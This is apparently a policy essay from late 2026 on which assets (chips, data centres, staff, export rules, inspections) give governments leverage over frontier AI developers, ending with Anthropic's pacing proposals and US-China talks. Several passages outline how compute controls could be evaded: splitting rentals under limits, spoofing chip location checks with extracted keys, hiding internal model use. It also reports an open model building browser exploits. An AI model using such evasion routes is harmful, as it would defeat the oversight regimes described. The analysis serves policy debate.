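By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 matched a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other measures suggest that open models are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.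 A lag of three to seven months fits most of this evidence.

The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and others then work out the method and catch up. So a closed developer's lead is most valuable just after a breakthrough.

Once weights are public, no supplier or government can withdraw them. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, uses this fact to argue against relying on a kill switch. Krikorian points out that a developer's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, so it has no effect on people who were never customers. That is right about weights already in circulation, but a government can still act before a developer publishes the next set,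 and it may have good reason to. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Mozilla's Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

The owners of chips keep some power over the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200s. Few people own that much hardware, and a cloud company can refuse to rent it to them. This power also fades over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

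Open models are widely used but earn little. Mozilla found that they do about a third of the world's AI work for 4% of the revenue, though according to Business Standard (2026), that third is a share of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Many large businesses buy elsewhere. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but puts the share at 20%. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that closed models earn six to twelve times as much as open ones for the same amount of work.

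Open models bring in so little revenue that their supply depends on companies with other reasons to release them, and those reasons can change. Meta championed open models in 2024 but had retreated from them by early 2026. Owners of complementary assets have a steadier motive, since cheap models increase demand for whatever people need to run them. Amazon, which rents out chips, published Ergo's weights in December, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted an open letter in July against strict limits on open models. Chipmakers and cloud companies can therefore profit from the spread of open models, even though it weakens everyone's control, including their own, over how people use models.

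Distillation also helps followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about four billion tokens (small units of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small copies are less capable. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while its smallest copy scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much compute as a rival. A frontier developer can also limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers, though it would lose some revenue.

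### Training spread over many sites

A developer that could train a model across many small data centres would depend less on any one landlord, utility or town. The difficulty is communication between sites. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that, with a typical home connection and steps of under ten minutes, this method could train a model of at most 600 million parameters. Newer methods reduce communication by letting each site work alone for longer and compressing what it sends.

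The largest public example of decentralized training in 2025 was DiLoCoX, a framework that 0G reports scaling to 107 billion parameters in June. In March 2026, volunteers completed Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*). Every volunteer had to hold the whole model, which took eight Nvidia B200 chips costing about $50 an hour in total. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a way to train without each participant holding the whole model. Its run in June used 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at $1.25 an hour each.

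TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* puts Orion's training speed at 65% of a single site's. The same work would therefore take 54% more chip time, so spreading it out would save money only if the scattered chips were more than 35% cheaper to rent, as old, idle chips may well be. But these projects are far from the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷, or 2,000 times as many. Even at full speed, Orion's 48 chips would need more than two thousand years to do that many.

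The largest companies will probably benefit more from distributed training than volunteers will. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a system that trains across distant sites over connections of ordinary internet speed, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would. It can also combine two generations of TPU in one run, so old chips remain useful for longer and a cutoff of new ones would do less harm. Local governments lose the most leverage, because Google could move part of a run away from a county that imposed conditions. A national government can still regulate every site in its territory, but may find it harder to notice that several modest data centres are working on one model.

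### Rules based on the size of a training run

Several laws use training compute to identify which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier developers is 10²⁶. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years, and California's law will no longer cover new models of that ability.

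Developers have also found ways to improve models without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Developers can also get better results from the same weights by letting reasoning models and agents work longer, using more compute on each task. A rule about training won't account for that improvement.

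If a regulator instead counted all the compute a developer uses, a company serving a billion harmless conversations might face the same duties as one running a secret and dangerous research project. Chip limits have a similar weakness. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The American rule on remote access measures raw computing power, so if a typical cluster improved at the same rate, one exactly at the limit could do about 77% more agent work than one at the limit a year earlier.

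The shift towards running models also gives the owners of compute more leverage. A developer can finish training before anyone objects, but it needs chips every day to serve customers and operate agents, and the owner of the data centre could stop both. However, the amount of compute needed for any given task is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. It tracked the prices of open-weight models, where competition keeps profits low, and removed the part of the price decline due to cheaper hardware.

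### Which researchers do agents replace?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing suitable ones.

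The AI agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex code for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They are therefore replacing routine monitoring and repair first. This makes engineers who can get a model to run cheaply on a particular chip relatively scarcer, along with people who have the judgement to pick promising experiments and reject bad results. Researchers complained to OpenAI about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". People's advantage here may be temporary, however. The same researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

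AI agents that can do research will probably reduce the leverage of staff as a group. The threat to quit by more than 700 OpenAI employees in 2023 worked because the company could not operate without them. A developer whose agents can keep experiments going could survive a walkout for longer. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A few researchers with rare judgement may gain bargaining power, but a small group is easier to pay off, and fewer people would know if the company skipped a safety test.

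As research comes to depend less on hiring and more on compute, staff lose leverage and chip suppliers gain it. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. List prices exceed what the agents cost OpenAI to run, but the sums are growing quickly, as Emberson shows in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

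Automation could also shorten every delay that a restriction causes. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If that applied to research generally, a restriction that once delayed a developer by two years would now delay it by about 13 months. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful. AI agents can do little to speed up the construction of a chip factory, so the assets that take longest to build should lose the least leverage.

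### Why frontier developers still need more chips

The leading developers are buying more compute even as they use it more efficiently, which suggests that efficiency isn't making compute unimportant. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing capacity between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Developers use each saving to train a more capable model or serve more customers, and they still want more chips.

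Gains in algorithmic efficiency partly depend on compute, since researchers have to test new methods, often at large scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this dependence in a mathematical model of how fast AI agents learn to complete longer tasks. In the model, halving the growth in compute also halves the rate of progress. If the model is right, chipmakers and power companies influence the pace of the whole field, and developers cannot escape that influence through better algorithms.

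The United States is best placed to use this dependence, because about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there and only about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The leverage it gets from controlling new chips may already be slightly past its peak. If total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, rather than 3.3-fold as before, chips added that year make up about 62% of the total, down from 70%.

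Compute gives lasting leverage over developers that want to be at the frontier, but its leverage over those willing to be a year behind fades much sooner.

### How long might each kind of leverage last?

The durations in the table are rough judgements for late 2026, assuming that research doesn't speed up much further and that developers start looking for alternatives now.

| Asset | Likely duration of leverage | Evidence |
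|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | More than ten years | ASML took about 13 years to get from prototypes to volume production, and has no competitor |
| Advanced chip factories | Five to ten years | TSMC needed about four years for its first Arizona plant, with a process it already knew |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months for one maker, several years for a government that binds all three | Buyers moved from SK hynix to Samsung within months |
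| One company's accelerators | Months to two years | Most leading American developers use several kinds or plan to |
| All new accelerators, under American export controls | Until at least 2030 against Chinese developers | With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 5 to 17 times China's compute in 2030 |
| Data centres already in use | Two to three years | A new one takes that long to build, and agents need compute every day |
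| Electricity and land | Up to seven years at one site, much less if the developer can go elsewhere | Grid queues in Virginia are long, but xAI opened a site with its own turbines in 122 days |
| Investors' money | Already slight for Anthropic | The company expected to hold about $249 billion after its listing |
| Text and archives | Already slight, except for current news | Developers keep old copies and can buy or generate substitutes |
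| Expert-made training tasks | A few years where software cannot check the answer | Models can already practise mathematics and programming without human graders |
| Research staff acting together | One to three years | Agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months |
| App stores and messaging services | Years over a newcomer, slight over a famous developer | ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users without being any major phone's main assistant |
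| A single large customer | About a month | Anthropic's growth would replace a tenth of its revenue in four weeks |
| Government permission to offer a closed model | Three to seven months for a given ability, but renewed with each new frontier model | Raschka and Barry measured how soon open-weight models catch up |

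## Which assets could a safety regime use?

A safety regime may need to see what a developer is training, and to delay the training, attach conditions to it or stop it. Data centres can serve all four purposes, but most other assets serve only one or two. For example, a government that controls chip factories can slow the whole industry for years, but it can't learn from them what a developer is currently training.

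| Task | Assets that could do it | Assets that fail the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| See what a developer is training | Data centres, cloud contracts, research staff | Chip factories and app stores, whose owners cannot see training |
| Delay training | New accelerators, data centres already in use | Archives, single customers and one town's land, which a developer can replace |
| Attach conditions | Data centres with inspectors inside, government permission to sell | Investors' money, which Anthropic can now refuse |
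| Stop a training run | Data centres already in use | Lithography machines, because factories could go on making chips without new ones |

Permission to sell is less useful than the speed of the June order suggests, because a developer barred from selling a model can still use it internally, for example to help build the next one. To affect training itself, a regime therefore has to rely mainly on compute, and governments and researchers have proposed four ways to use it.

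### Reporting large training runs

A compute threshold requires a developer to report a model once its training passes a set number of operations. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, at six operations per parameter per token.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. California's 2025 law applies above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. In the US, a federal order that President Biden signed in October 2023 also required reporting at 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

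The greatest weakness of a training compute threshold is that the regulator depends on the developer's own count of the compute it used. Training methods also improve, so within a few years developers can reach a given ability with less compute than any fixed threshold. California reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded company that has no product yet could train a frontier model and avoid most of them.

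### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

The owner of a data centre can check a developer's reported compute use against its own records. In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office a year later.

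The November 2026 rule on remote access partly serves the same purpose, though indirectly. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about a data centre's customers, and American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Suppliers therefore have to ask data centres about their customers' ultimate parent companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds that the rule still applies after a foreign company has built the chips into its own equipment. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

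A cluster at the rule's limit, about 758 H200s, would take just over a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations if the training run achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed, which is typical. But unlinked data centres count separately, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent slightly less than the limit from each of 20 unrelated operators and have about 15,000 chips. It would struggle to train one model across them, but it could use them to serve customers.

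Middlemen are another problem. Rhodium Group reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List of restricted buyers. A supplier that checked only its direct customer's name would have seen a Singapore company.

Customer checks by cloud companies miss developers that own the data centers they train in, which is the biggest gap for a safety regime. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own buildings, so a duty on cloud companies to check their customers would have Google reporting on itself. The duty would have to cover every owner of a large cluster, and owners that train their own models would need an outside auditor.

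### Chips that report their location or limit their use

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it look closer.

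In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software for its chips, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracts the key can respond to the check from a machine in Singapore while the chip runs in Shenzhen, and a chip kept offline doesn't respond at all. The checks also don't show what the chip is doing, or for whom.

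*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes two designs for limiting how chips are used. In *offline licensing*, a chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner obtains a new coded licence. A regime could therefore stop a developer by withholding licences, without sending anyone to its premises. A *fixed set* lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, so the owner can't combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

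Both designs would have to withstand an owner with a good laboratory and years to search for a flaw. They would also be hard to sell abroad. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, though the company denied building any. A chip that did contain an American off-switch would help Huawei win customers.

Chips already in use would lack the new features, but rapid growth in computing capacity makes this a smaller problem. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and few chips retire, chips sold after a given date will supply 85% of it two years later.

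### Inspectors in each other's data centres

An agreement between rival states needs evidence that neither side can fake. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on. The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model, and inspectors repeat parts of the training to see whether the log and the saved weights match. They need to check only a sample of chips. If a forbidden run used one in every hundred declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

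$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not easily break the cap.

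Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, 10,000 H100-class chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which a large factory could also use. They could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁶ in nearly ten months. The smuggled chips in China make it hard even to establish a starting count. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts is right, about a million chips are in places their owners have reason to hide. China would have to admit to having them before anyone could inspect them.

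### What Anthropic can do alone

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The sequel, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it should have five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the dangers each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally.
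- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** The government could block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

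The plan relies on legal orders at home and on chips abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for Congress. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier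 model in research on more capable ones.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this estimate is probably slightly low. The estimated delay is shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the model it starts training in January can benefit from six more weeks of ideas.

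Competition limits the value of the delay even if research stops. Suppose the leading developer is *L* days ahead of its closest rival and stops all work for *d* days. The first developer to reach a given ability then arrives later by

$$\min(d,L)$$

days. With a lead of 30 days, a six-week stop buys 30 days, and so does a stop of a year. A condition on every developer buys the full *d*. It also removes the penalty for being careful, since nobody gains customers while another company waits. A total of 1,386 employees of frontier developers made much the same point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the whole field.

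The waiting period matters more because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept in place throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement.

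Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

American developers already have one joint commitment, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would make it binding on all six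 companies.

### Who would have to agree?

The United States could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI by ordinary law, without using control over the chip supply. That control would be useful for reaching developers in other countries and for penalizing any developer that tries to leave. Six governments have enough control over chip production to help or obstruct a safety regime.

| Government | What it controls | Steps it has already taken | Reason to hold back |
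|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designers, key tools, most of the world's AI data centres | Export controls since 2022 | Its lead and its companies' profits |
| Taiwan | TSMC's main factories | Restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC in 2025 | The world's need for its chips is part of its protection against China |
| Netherlands | ASML | Refuses to license EUV sales to China | ASML's other sales in China |
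| South Korea | SK hynix and Samsung | Few controls of its own; American rules cover its advanced memory | Both companies have large factories in China |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| China | SMIC, Huawei's chips, rare-earth refining | Its own export controls on rare earths | It wants to be self-reliant |

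American law already applies to chips made in the four allied countries, so the United States could start a regime without their consent. But it would need their consent to keep the regime going for decades, because Dutch and Japanese engineers service the chipmaking machines, and an ally that resented the rules could help its companies replace American parts.

Nobody can supply China's agreement for it. Suppose the United States had 12 times China's compute, Rhodium's figure for 2027 under strict enforcement, and then froze its own capacity while China's grew 50% a year. China would catch up in about six years. If Chinese developers also needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, they would reach the frozen American level in

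$$\frac{\ln 12}{\ln(1.5\times 3)}\approx 1.7$$

years. Chip controls without China can therefore give a regime a pause of a year or two. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and concludes that this probably requires a deal with China.

The United States could offer access to its chips in such a deal. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Chinese developers rent American chips through American cloud companies. The contracts could require safety tests, and the cloud company could cut off any customer that skipped them. This arrangement would shrink the American lead in compute, and China might refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

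### Would such power do more harm than good?

The most serious worry is abuse by the officials who would run the regime. In the US, they include Emil Michael, who, as Rasser notes, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with a god complex. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing risk is too immature, but would still rather give the power to the government than trust the companies. A regime can reduce the danger by choosing conditions that require little judgement, such as whether 60 days have passed, which anyone with access to the records can check. A hostile official would find a condition like "unacceptable risk" much easier to abuse.

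Many critics also expect regulation to protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for the race to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The objection is strong against licences to buy chips, which an established developer's lawyers can obtain more easily than a newcomer's. But it is weak against the proposed waiting period, which applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a follower could keep working while the leader waited, narrowing the gap.

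Strict rules could also push developers into secrecy. A secret frontier-scale training run would be difficult, since it would need hundreds of megawatts and a supplier willing to break the law. A company could much more easily hide its internal use of a finished model. Inspectors who count chips would not notice whether a new model was being used to help design its successor, so embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers matter more for the speed limit than any chip feature. Smaller secret projects would remain possible, and a regime that caps training at a low level would have to find them all.

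The hardest problem is that the states with the most leverage want to win the AI race. The United States built its chip controls to stay ahead of China, and a government with a lead will be tempted to use a safety regime to extend it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then resume slowly if China refused a deal. Neither plan removes the temptation, but inspections that applied equally to both countries would make cheating easier to detect and therefore riskier.

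### What the talks of autumn 2026 provide

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description of the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives almost the same account of the agreement. Both governments planned another exchange by the end of November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left the competition over technology unresolved.

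The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

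If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But the channel depends on each government choosing to report incidents. Neither country has announced a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect data centres, and the United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting.
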